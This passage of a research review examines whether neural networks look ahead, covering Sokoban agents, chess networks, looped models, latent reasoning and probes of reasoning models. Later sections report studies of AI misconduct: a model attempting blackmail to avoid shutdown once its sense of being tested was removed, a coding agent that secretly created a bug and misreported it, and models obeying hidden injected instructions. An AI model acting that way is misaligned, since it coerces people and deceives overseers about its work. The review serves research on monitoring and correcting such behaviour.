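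But such a program has to contain correct information about which squares lead to which, and so does this network. The kernel for pushing right activates the square to the right, which is where the box would end up. Negative values at walls rule out impossible pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network has learned "some components of a transition model". This modest wording is appropriate because the kernels give only the next position of one box, while a full forward model would predict the whole board, including the agent's new position and any routes that the moved box now blocks. The researchers also can't yet explain how the agent switches between boxes to save steps, or why shifting an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

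The network also doesn't seem to choose between routes by comparing their predicted rewards. In one experiment, the researchers started the hidden state with two unfinished paths from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to connect. Every step reduces the reward, so a system that compared predicted outcomes should have chosen the shorter path, but the network chose the longer one. When the researchers left three squares missing from the long path and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. The network normally finds short routes because they connect sooner.

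In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They could not find a value for each plan in the hidden state, and concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't search in this sense. The later paper is more favourable to the idea that it does, arguing that the values in the path channels work somewhat like a score because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the agent selects the highest one.

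The objection therefore doesn't count against anticipation. A wall far from the box can erase a path and change the first push, so representations of later pushes shape earlier ones. The objection is stronger against the claim that the agent has a forward model it could use for other purposes. The bias toward short routes is part of how the paths grow, so if the game rewarded long routes, this network would need different kernels and not just a new scoring rule.

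### Look-ahead without recurrence in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It runs once per position and, unlike the DRC, carries nothing over to the next move.

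The experiments used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, its hidden state at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

The test was to patch in the state of one square from a slightly altered board. Patching the square where the third move ends, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect on the first move. In layer 10, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, no square had a comparable effect. One attention head often carried information from the destination of the third move back to that of the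 first. A probe could identify the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues followed only a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also studied positions with two good lines. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other. A network that compares the lines would be expected to behave this way, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Cruz also found weaker signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves.

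Even when look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different one. In 87 percent of them, the solution involved giving up material. Signs of look-ahead were still present, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, but the last layers gave more weight to safe play. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats led it to solve 71.7 percent of these puzzles. Similarly, evidence that a plan influences the Sokoban agent's behaviour doesn't show that the plan always determines it.

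Leela shows that a network can look ahead without recurrence. But unlike the Sokoban agent, it had the advantage of learning to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the program, so its training targets already reflected look-ahead. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) both found signs of plans in a ResNet, a network with many layers and no recurrence, which they had trained on reward rather than on search results.

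Recurrence isn't sufficient either. In tests by Guez and colleagues, a recurrent network without the grid layout solved 74 percent of Sokoban levels, while a ResNet, which isn't recurrent, solved 96 percent. A layout that matches the board and enough layers to trace a route seem to matter at least as much as recurrence.

Recurrence lets the DRC keep extending a path for as long as it delays its first push, and retain that path while carrying it out. A network without recurrence has to finish looking ahead within a fixed number of layers and start again at every move. Waiting would not improve its plan, because it always produces the same output for the same board.

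## Looped models: whether repeated internal computation looks ahead

The Sokoban agent's network is recurrent both over time, from one move to the next, and in depth, through repeated passes over each board. Recurrence over time adds new input at each step, whereas recurrence in depth processes the same input again. For example, when Huginn applies its looped layers 32 times to "The capital of Texas is", its only input is still those five words.

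The extra passes would be looking ahead if each one computed a later state from an earlier one, as a chess player does when following a line of moves. But they might only be refining a single answer.

### Refining an answer or taking steps

Refinement ends at a fixed point, a state that another pass leaves unchanged:

z* = f(z*, x)

where x is the input and f is the shared block of layers. Suppose f halves the state and adds the input, so f(z, x) = z/2 + x. If x is 3 and the state starts at 0, the next states are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, and they approach 6, because 6/2 + 3 = 6. From a start of 20, the states are 13, 9.5, 7.75 and 6.875, which also approach 6. Each state is a rough version of the final one.

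Suppose the input is a list of links: 3 leads to 11, 11 to 6, 6 to 2 and 2 to 9. A network that must output the number four steps from 3 might compute 11, 6 and 2 before reaching 9. Each of these numbers depends on the one before, and the first three are not approximations to 9. If the network does work this way, a probe should find 11, 6, 2 and 9 in that order, one after each pass.

A network could also reach 9 step by step and stay there, so reaching a fixed point doesn't rule out intermediate steps. But ordered steps aren't always anticipation. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a network may first identify John Lennon, but this is an intermediate result, not a future event. The steps are a form of looking ahead only if they represent something that would come later, such as the position after the next move.

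In theory, looped models can work through a problem step by step internally. In 2025, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues constructed one in which m loops reproduce m steps of a written chain of thought, although Le and colleagues point out that it also needs m extra token positions, a wider hidden state and more attention heads. Training may not produce a similar model. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) notes that a loss that depends only on the final answer doesn't require any particular sequence of intermediate steps.

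### What looped language models do

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on school maths questions and measured how quickly the hidden state approached its final value. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, each layer had its own fixed point, so the state changed from layer to layer but went through nearly the same cycle in every loop.

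In each loop, Ouro, Parcae and the converted Llama also did roughly the same work that an ordinary transformer, or its middle layers, does in one pass. The way attention spread over the text changed from layer to layer in a pattern similar to an ordinary transformer's, and the pattern restarted with each loop. Huginn also repeated a pattern, but a different one. This looks more like refinement than a series of different steps.

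Whether a model settles depends partly on whether it receives the prompt again in every loop. In the numerical example, f adds x at each pass. If x only set the starting value and f only halved the state, the state would shrink to zero whatever x was. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama receive the prompt in every loop, but Ouro receives it only at the start. When Blayney and colleagues tested untrained networks, none settled without repeated input.

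A settled state doesn't show when the model reached its answer. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) read the most probable next token after every loop in eight models. In six of them, 76 to 89 percent of the answer tokens were already final after the first loop. Huginn was slower, with 33 percent final after the first loop and 90 percent after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops.

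Between the easiest and hardest levels of a set of competition maths problems, the number of times the top token changed differed by less than 0.08 per token. If the loops were steps in a solution, the difference should be larger, because harder problems would need more steps. The smaller Ouro model, trained with four loops, predicted the next token of the prompt less accurately when it ran for six. But these measurements cover only next-token prediction, and a loop that leaves that prediction unchanged could still compute something for later positions to retrieve through attention, which would be pre-caching.

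Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked directly for intermediate steps in Huginn. They gave it sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If Huginn worked in steps, the 6 should become prominent in its hidden state before the 7. In 67 sums it got right, the intermediate result and the final answer both became prominent quickly in the early loops, with the final answer ahead. In most cases the intermediate result moved ahead around the sixth loop, which could mean that the model was rechecking its answer, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

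Extra loops also helped much less than written reasoning. On a set of school maths problems, Huginn scored 3.1 percent with 4 loops, 4.9 percent with 32, and no higher with 256. When it could write out its steps, it scored 24.9 percent by the stricter of two scoring methods.

The failure to find steps is weaker evidence than the scores because the readings depended heavily on the decoding method. After the last of Huginn's four looped layers, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse". When Lu and colleagues first passed the same state through the model's final layers, they got digits.

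In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) translated hidden states into words by estimating how each state affects later ones. When a prompt asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, they could read "Italy", a word not in the prompt, from the hidden state of the looped model Ouro in the second and third loops. At the end of each loop, Ouro converted its state into a form suited to predicting the next token, then recomputed the concept in the next loop. To change such a concept, the researchers had to intervene in every remaining loop. Huginn, another looped model, kept its concepts active through all 16 loops by continually recomputing them from the prompt. Both models can therefore contain an intermediate result, but it recurs or persists across loops instead of giving way to the next result, as it would in a step-by-step solution.

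### Chains that need successive steps

Ordinary text rarely forces a model to work through a long chain internally. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on a task that does. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links between 16 numbered points that form a ring, then asks which point you reach after a given number of steps from a given start. The example with 3, 11, 6, 2 and 9 comes from this task. The models were never told during training which points lie along the way.

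In a model with four layers and eight loops, linear probes found the points along an eight-step route in order, at roughly one per loop. A model with two layers and 16 loops also advanced about one step per loop in two of three training runs, and finished by the twelfth loop. A model with eight layers and only four loops covered several steps in each loop. The models had evidently adapted the number of steps per loop to the number of loops available.

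An ordinary 32-layer transformer never solved the task with the same training settings, but did so in four of five runs with a lower learning rate. On four-step questions, the probes found no point beyond the start in its first 25 layers, and all the later points appeared between layers 26 and 30. A correct answer therefore doesn't imply the gradual progress seen in the looped models.

To test whether the looped model used these states, the researchers replaced the state at the end of the prompt with one from a prompt that had the same links but a different starting point. In two of three training runs, making this swap after the second loop or later always led the model to give the answer for the other starting point. In the third run, the swap worked only from the sixth loop onward.

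This shows that the copied state matters, but not that the model continues from the point it has reached, because the state might also contain the other run's starting point. A stricter test copied the state from a run with the same starting point but different links. A model that continued from the copied point should have followed the links in its own prompt from there. This happened in only one of five training runs. The evidence that the points appear in order is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model uses each one to find the next.

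Sesodia and colleagues suggest why Huginn showed no such sequence. Its developers varied the number of loops during training and backpropagated errors through only the last eight, so training did less to tie particular steps to particular loops. Ordinary text also rarely has a single correct intermediate state at each step. Lu and colleagues didn't train probes, which might have found steps that their methods missed.

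*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of facts that a model has to recall from its weights. When asked who the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" is, an ordinary transformer tends to find Lennon in its early layers and look up his spouse in later ones. If it has stored the fact about his spouse only in its early layers, it can't use it for the second step. A looped model runs the same layers again, so the fact is available at both steps.

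The models were trained on invented facts about 2,000 entities, with 5 percent of the facts kept out of all two-step training questions. A four-layer network that ran only once never learned to combine these held-out facts. With two or more loops, it learned to combine them, but only after memorising the training questions and then mastering new combinations of the other facts. As it improved, the intermediate entity became readable at an earlier depth than the final answer.

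Each step here takes the current entity and a relation and gives the next entity, just as a forward model takes the current state and an action and gives the next state. This isn't prediction, because the entities aren't states in time and the relations aren't actions. But a network that had learned how moves change a puzzle could use the same mechanism to simulate several moves in a row.

Running more loops also let the models follow longer chains than those in their training data, but with too many loops their answers got worse, a problem known as overthinking. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) attributes overthinking to each loop usually passing on only its latest state, so later loops can overwrite useful results.

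### Small puzzle solvers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), introduced in 2025, is a looped network with only 27 million weights that solves Sudokus and mazes. It updates one of its two hidden states several times for each update of the other. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single smaller network instead. Both models output a whole solved grid at once.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error on very hard Sudokus falls smoothly with each pass when averaged over many puzzles. On a single puzzle, the error typically stays level for many passes, then suddenly drops to zero. Sometimes the network settles on a wrong grid and never leaves it. They conclude that HRM guesses at solutions until it settles on one.

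HRM also didn't always keep a correct solution once it had reached one. When Ren and Liu gave it Sudokus with only a row or a single cell missing, it kept the correct solution only about 75 percent of the time. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0 to 59.9 percent. Running many attempts, with altered inputs and several trained copies of the network, raised accuracy further to 96.9 percent.

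Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describe HRM's work on Sudoku as gradual refinement. Setting its slower state to zero on the first of 16 passes lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points, and doing so on the last pass lowered it by 26.0 points. But these are averages, which can rise smoothly even if the model solves each puzzle in a sudden jump, so gradual refinement and sudden jumps are compatible accounts.

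Mazes are a better test of looking ahead, because a route is a sequence of future positions. Most of HRM's route was in place after the first pass, whereas if the model simulated a walk, the route should grow from pass to pass. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that HRM and TRM change early on mazes and over more passes on Sudoku. A single pass contains several layers, so it could trace some of the route, but the repeated passes mainly refine the result.

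HRM is another case in which a successful probe didn't identify what the network uses. Rodrigues and Kang used probes to read properties such as broken Sudoku rules from its hidden state with about 90 percent accuracy. Removing the directions the probes used had no more effect than removing random directions.

A looped network's state can keep changing after the network has finished reasoning. Suppose one part of the remaining distance to a fixed point halves with each pass, while another is multiplied by −0.9. After ten passes, the first has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original size, but the second is still at 35 percent and changes sign every time. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) reports slowly fading oscillations like this in HRM and the related Fixed-Point Reasoning Model. Removing the oscillation near the solution made the Fixed-Point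 Reasoning Model settle sooner without changing its answer. Suppressing it earlier lowered performance, so oscillation can be useful before the network has found the answer.

### A looped agent in Sokoban

*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model to choose actions. The agent loops up to 16 times on the current board and stops when its probabilities for the next move have almost stopped changing. Unlike the original Sokoban agent, it carries nothing over to the next move. It learned Sokoban from reward and solved about twice as many levels as an ordinary transformer with 16 times as many weights.

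To test whether the agent was forming a plan, the researchers solved 50,000 new levels with a separate program and trained probes to read the best future box pushes from the agent's hidden state. Random guessing among the 16 possible pushes would be right about 6 percent of the time.

| Push the probe had to predict | Accuracy after 1 loop | Accuracy after 16 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 50% | 75% |
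| Fourth | 30% | 45% |
| Sixteenth | 27% | 30% |

A probe given only the encoded board identified 27 percent of next pushes and 16 percent of sixteenth pushes, so the network had added information about both. Some information about the sixteenth push was present after one loop, and the next 15 loops added little. This suggests that each loop does not simulate one more push, since distant pushes would then become readable later than near ones. The network seems to form a rough plan immediately and then work mostly on its next few pushes.

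In levels it solved, the agent also used more loops when more pushes remained, averaging about 6 loops with one push remaining and more than 10 with 19 remaining. In levels it failed, there was no clear relationship. The pattern in solved levels suggests that the agent's extra computation is related to planning. It differs from the looped language models, where harder problems hardly changed the pattern of computation.

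These results are weaker evidence of planning than those from the original Sokoban agent. The probes predicted a solver's best pushes, which may not be the ones the agent would make. Rusch and colleagues also didn't alter the agent's representations of these pushes to see whether its moves changed.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some models reason in a series of vectors instead of words. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input without converting it into a token. Each vector takes up a new position in the sequence, as a written word would.

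Supporters argue that a vector can hold several possible paths at once. Writing "left" commits a model to that path, but a vector might represent both "left" and "right" until one proves to be a dead end. They call this superposition, a term that elsewhere refers to packing many features into few units. If they are right, such a model represents possible futures that it later rejects.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested this in three settings. The first was Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds an existing model a weighted mixture of tokens:

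e = Σ pₖ eₖ

Here eₖ is the vector for token k and pₖ is its probability. If "left" has a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the input is 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right". In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, replacing the mixture with its most probable token barely changed the hidden states. One reason is that a single token usually dominated the mixture. When several tokens had substantial probability, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions.

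The second setting applied Coconut to pretrained models, which had to follow chains of made-up categories, such as "every dax is a wug", to decide which of two categories an individual belongs to. Removing all the vector thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point in four models. The final answer already dominated the first thought, so the models had apparently found it while reading the question. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites a further result against the claim. Training Coconut on several valid chains for the same question didn't improve it, although a model that could hold several paths might be expected to benefit.

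Small models trained from scratch to use vector thoughts behaved differently. A two-layer model answered 94.5 percent of questions correctly with its thoughts and 13.8 percent without them. Its vectors gave the most weight to the correct next category and some weight to other categories reachable from the current one. Wide, shallow models did better than narrow, deep ones with the same number of parameters, which fits the idea that holding several candidates takes up space in the vector.

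These models represent alternatives, but the alternatives may only reflect uncertainty about a single step. Each vector was trained to predict one particular category, and a model that could not determine which one would give some weight to several. To show that a model follows the paths in parallel, a researcher could remove one candidate from a vector and check whether the categories that follow from it, and only those, disappear from the next vector.

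## Reasoning models: what is settled before it is written

A looped model repeats its computation internally, whereas a reasoning model repeats it by writing text, with each step becoming input for the next. Its chain of thought can run to thousands of words, so the hidden state could encode the answer long before the model writes it. If the answer is already in the state when the chain begins, the chain may only be justifying a conclusion the model has reached. If the answer appears in the state only near the last step, the model is working it out as it writes.

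A probe could find three different things early. Suppose a model has to determine whether the digit 7 appears an even or an odd number of times in a list. Its hidden state might contain the final answer, such as "odd", or the route to it, such as going through the list in groups of five. It might also contain a general tendency, such as to give up and guess or to go back and recount. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, since a model can be likely to give up even when its hidden state doesn't contain the answer.

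### When the final answer becomes readable

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for early answers and routes in 12 tasks. Three tasks need an explicit series of steps: counting digits as in the example above, deciding whether a path connects two points, and finding the largest sum of any part of a list. Five others involve maths or logic, and four depend mainly on knowledge or reading comprehension. The researchers turned the maths problems into multiple-choice questions so that every task had a fixed set of possible answers.

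The researchers studied the open reasoning model Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote much shorter and more regular reasoning chains, so they treat its results as an upper limit on how far ahead such models plan.

Their probe converts a hidden state h into probabilities for every token in the model's vocabulary:

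p = softmax(g((h + e)A) B L)

The table A reduces the hidden state to 256 numbers, g is a fixed non-linear function, and B expands the result to the hidden state's original size. L is the model's output step, which stays fixed while the probe learns A, B and e. The vector e specifies how many tokens ahead the probe predicts, and the probe omits it when the target is the final answer.

In the counting task, the answer became readable only after the models had counted the last digit. With one digit left, the probe gave the final answer an average probability of 51 percent in both models, which is chance level. Immediately after the last digit, the average was 97 percent for the smaller model and 94 percent for Qwen3-32B. In the path task, the answer became readable only once the chain had traced a complete path or loop.

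The 51 percent is striking because the whole list is in the prompt. With one digit left, the model needed to check only that digit to know the answer, and the probe found no sign that it had. But counting is an especially hard test. Knowing that the count is even so far doesn't help predict whether the total will be even, so the model can't form a partial answer that gradually improves. Without a chain of thought, both models did little better than chance on this task.

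For questions about common sense and general knowledge, however, the probe's accuracy rose well above chance within the first few tokens of the chain. Xu and colleagues argue that this early signal is a rough guess, not the result of a planned route, because in almost all tasks the probe was less accurate than the model answering without a chain, which was in turn less accurate than the model answering with one.

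That comparison is good evidence that the model hadn't silently finished its reasoning, because if it had, the early signal would be about as accurate as the final answer. It is weaker evidence that the early state contains only a guess. A probe can miss information that the model holds in another form. Also, a model prompted to answer directly can use its last layers for the answer, while a model starting a chain of reasoning has to use them to choose its next word.

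Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens, then measured how evenly the probe spread its probability over the possible answers. If most of the probability fell on one answer, they stopped the chain and had the model answer directly. This skipped 16.2 percent of the chains for one set of common-sense questions and none in the counting task. Across all tasks, it lowered average accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points. Since the model gave the answer, not the probe, the result shows that the early state distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

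### Little sign of a planned route

To look for the route, Xu and colleagues first trained a probe to predict each of the next eight tokens from a single hidden state, counting a prediction as correct if the real token was among the probe's top five. In the smaller model, accuracy was above 50 percent for the next two tokens and then generally declined. It stayed higher for longer in tasks such as counting, where every chain follows nearly the same pattern. Accuracy was lower for Qwen3-32B on all tasks.

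Predicting exact words is a strict test of planning, because a model could have planned to try substitution next without having settled on the wording. The second test avoids this problem by checking whether the length of a chain can be predicted from its first hidden states. In most tasks, the predictions were unreliable. They were accurate for counting and for the largest-sum task, but in those tasks the length of the chain is roughly proportional to the length of the list in the prompt. The predictions were poor in the path task, where the length depends on how far apart the two points are, which the model can't determine without tracing the path.

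These results strengthen the suspicion that the probes Dong and colleagues used to predict answer length were partly detecting the type of question. When Xu and colleagues' probe could not use such a shortcut, most of the apparent foresight disappeared.

Some information about the route may still be present in a less specific form. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that probes can predict how important a reasoning step is to the final answer before the model has written any later steps. Hidden states were more informative about importance than the words of the chain, and importance was not correlated with a step's length or position. A model could represent that a result matters without representing how it will use it.

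### Which sub-answers exist before the chain

A model might finish some parts of a long calculation before it starts to write. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, tested this with problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". They used ordinary open language models rather than models trained to reason, and showed the models three worked examples so that they would write out the steps in a fixed form. The models solved nearly all the problems. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and position.

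The table gives the probes' best accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B before the chain began. Every value is a single digit, so random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. During the chain, accuracy rose to 100 percent for all five values.

| Problem | Value | Operations needed | Accuracy before the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | B | 1 | 99.7% |
| A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | A | 2 | 54.7% |
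| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | C | 1 | 99.8% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | B | 2 | 49.0% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | A | 3 | 25.1% |

While reading the problem, the model therefore computed the values that need one operation, and it computed most of the others in the chain. The order of the equations made little difference. In "A=2+3, B=1+A; B=?", the model could have computed A before it reached the equation for B, but the probe's accuracy for B before the chain was still only 52.1 percent.

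Kudo and colleagues say that the model resolves the multi-step values during the chain, but 54.7 percent is far above chance. The model may have computed some of these values early, or only narrowed them down. The probe may also have computed part of the answer itself, because the hidden state contains both B and the number to be added to it, and even a linear probe can do some addition.

The model also computed values it didn't need. In one type of problem, the worked examples made clear that a third equation was irrelevant to the question, yet the probe could read that equation's result with 99.1 percent accuracy before the chain of thought began. This resembles the pre-caching that Wu and colleagues found in their sine task. The model seems to prepare these early results routinely wherever one operation is enough, and they give little evidence that it has chosen a way to solve the problem.

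To test whether the model uses an early result, the researchers patched in hidden states from a problem with a different value of B. When the model then wrote its own chain, its answer always matched the new B. But when they made it follow the original chain up to the final answer, it always gave the original answer. The early value affected the answer only by changing the steps the model wrote before it.

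The patched positions seem to include the last digit of the equation for B, so patching may also have affected the number the model copied into its chain. That makes the first result weaker evidence that the model relies on a stored sum. The second result still shows that the final step depended on the written values.

### Predicting what the model will do

A model's dispositions seem to be readable earlier than answers it has to work out. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied six behaviours in four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The behaviours included complying with requests that a model might refuse, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and siding with a user whom other people had judged to be in the wrong.

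A reasoning model often doesn't have one fixed response to a prompt. When the researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt, between 23 and 88 percent of the prompts produced some responses that showed the behaviour and some that didn't, depending on the model and the behaviour. To find out when a response becomes settled, they cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times. They used the share of endings that showed the behaviour as its probability at that point.

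In one example, the model complied in seven of ten endings when the chain began "Okay, so I need to" and in four of ten when it began "Alright, so I need to". With so few endings, the difference could easily be chance. But the labels are more reliable taken together, and the researchers had one for every sentence of a large number of chains.

They trained linear probes to predict this probability from the hidden state at the end of each sentence, and tested them on separate prompts. Across 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the probes correctly identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91 percent of the time, with 20 combinations above 70 percent. Their probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for behaviours in free-form text and 20 to 30 for those in multiple-choice questions.

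Kortukov and colleagues distinguish these prediction features from detection features, which indicate that a behaviour is already present in the text. To compare the two, they trained a second set of probes only on final answers, where the model has already complied or refused. These probes were much worse at forecasting the outcome during the chain, although the gap narrowed towards the end. This suggests that the models represent a likely action differently from a completed one. Hidden states may instead have a different format in reasoning and in final answers, which would also make a probe trained on one fail on the other.

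The researchers then used the forecasts to control the models. At each step, a program sampled several possible next sentences, applied the probe to each and kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. In one test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally chose the option that favoured short-term reward 46.2 percent of the time. Selecting sentences to discourage that choice lowered the rate to 5.1 percent, and selecting them to encourage it raised the rate to 88.9 percent. The method changed all six behaviours in all four models, and it reduced text quality far less than adding a vector to the hidden state often did.

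This result answers one objection, that the probe might only recognise which prompts tend to lead to refusal, because here it had to distinguish between continuations of the same prompt. But the method influences the model only through the text it selects, and never changes the hidden state directly. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden state contains a useful forecast, but not that the model uses it. Part of what the probe detects may also be in the words, since a sentence such as "this request looks harmful" lets any reader guess what will probably follow.

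Zur, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), come closer to testing the hidden state itself. They report that it can be used to predict the range of final answers a model might reach, including ones it doesn't reach in the chain it is writing, and that steering it was more effective when the model was uncertain. The steering result fits the idea that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has committed to an answer. It doesn't prove that the model compares the alternatives, because a small push has more effect on any system that is evenly balanced between two outcomes.

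### The Jacobian lens

A probe finds only the quantity it was trained to find. The Jacobian lens instead lists the words that a hidden state tends to make the model say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Wang and Reid later applied it to looped models.

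The method measures what happens when one slightly changes the hidden state in a given layer. The change passes up through the remaining layers and, through attention, to later positions, where it alters the scores of possible words. In any single text, the effect depends on the context. Strengthening a representation of "spider" might raise the score of "8" if the sentence is about the number of legs. To find out what a state tends to make the model say in general, the researchers averaged the effects over many positions in 1,000 texts:

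J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all texts

Here h(t) is the hidden state in the chosen layer at position t, and h_final(t′) is the state in the final layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction stands for a table, called a Jacobian, that gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of h(t) on each number of h_final(t′). Each layer has its own J. To read a hidden state h, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's normal output step:

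word probabilities = softmax(W norm(J h))

W is the table the model uses to turn final states into word scores, and norm is a rescaling step. If J left the state unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The words at the top of the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers give "spider". To test whether the model uses such a concept, the researchers measured how strongly the directions for two words were present in the hidden state and swapped the two amounts. If the state contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", for example, they changed it to 1 and 5 and changed nothing else. After the swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8".

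On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap led Sonnet 4.5 to give the answer that fitted the new concept 70 percent of the time. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8". The same method changed a planned rhyme and the words leading up to it.

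The researchers also removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions and judge the sentiment of a text. It coped much better with school maths problems when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. This fits the patching results of Kudo and colleagues, since a model that has written down an intermediate value no longer has to hold it internally.

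The lens can also show signs of a disposition before the model writes anything. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. While the model read these messages, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed directions for words related to being tested, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So "leverage" and "threat" were poor predictors of what the unaltered model would do. They described options and dangers in the situation, while a separate representation that the situation was staged helped determine the outcome.

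### Changing conduct through an unasked question

If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for speech, training it to say different things about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted tasks at random turns and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reply with the help of principles from Anthropic's published guidelines for its conduct. The researchers then trained it to give the same reply without the principles in its prompt. They didn't train it on what to do next in the task.

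They tested the trained model without asking it the question. In one set of 27 cases, a coding agent had failed to find a bug and had secretly created one, and the model had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive the user, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

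After the training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "truth" in these situations. Removing 176 directions associated with such words raised the trained model's score in the bug cases from 0.07 to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. The role-play result is less clear, because removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the increase may therefore come from weakening ethical considerations in any model.

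### Whether "might say" is a prediction

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the lens as finding what the model "could talk about, if asked". There are some grounds for reading this as a prediction about a conversation that may never happen. The lens's formula includes effects on later words, and these seem to matter. Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), points out that versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests. The training experiment also changed the model's behavior by changing how it would answer a future question.

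But a tendency is not a forecast. A hidden state can lead the model to say "spider" if asked without representing that anyone will ask, just as a wine glass would break if dropped, though nothing in the glass represents a fall. The "if asked" comes from the researchers' calculation, which averages effects over a thousand other texts. A forecast can also turn out wrong, but a model that answers "8" and never mentions a spider has not made a mistake about the future.

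The readings support this view. Of the three lenses that Gurnee and colleagues compared, theirs was the worst at predicting the model's next word, which they regard as an advantage because they want to see the steps that lead to that word. In another experiment, the model read a list of animals that began with "shark", and the lens immediately gave "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After a few more animals, it gave nearly all the others on the 80-word list, including those the model had not yet read. The researchers think the model was representing the category, which the lens can express only as a collection of words, so the result need not be evidence of foresight.

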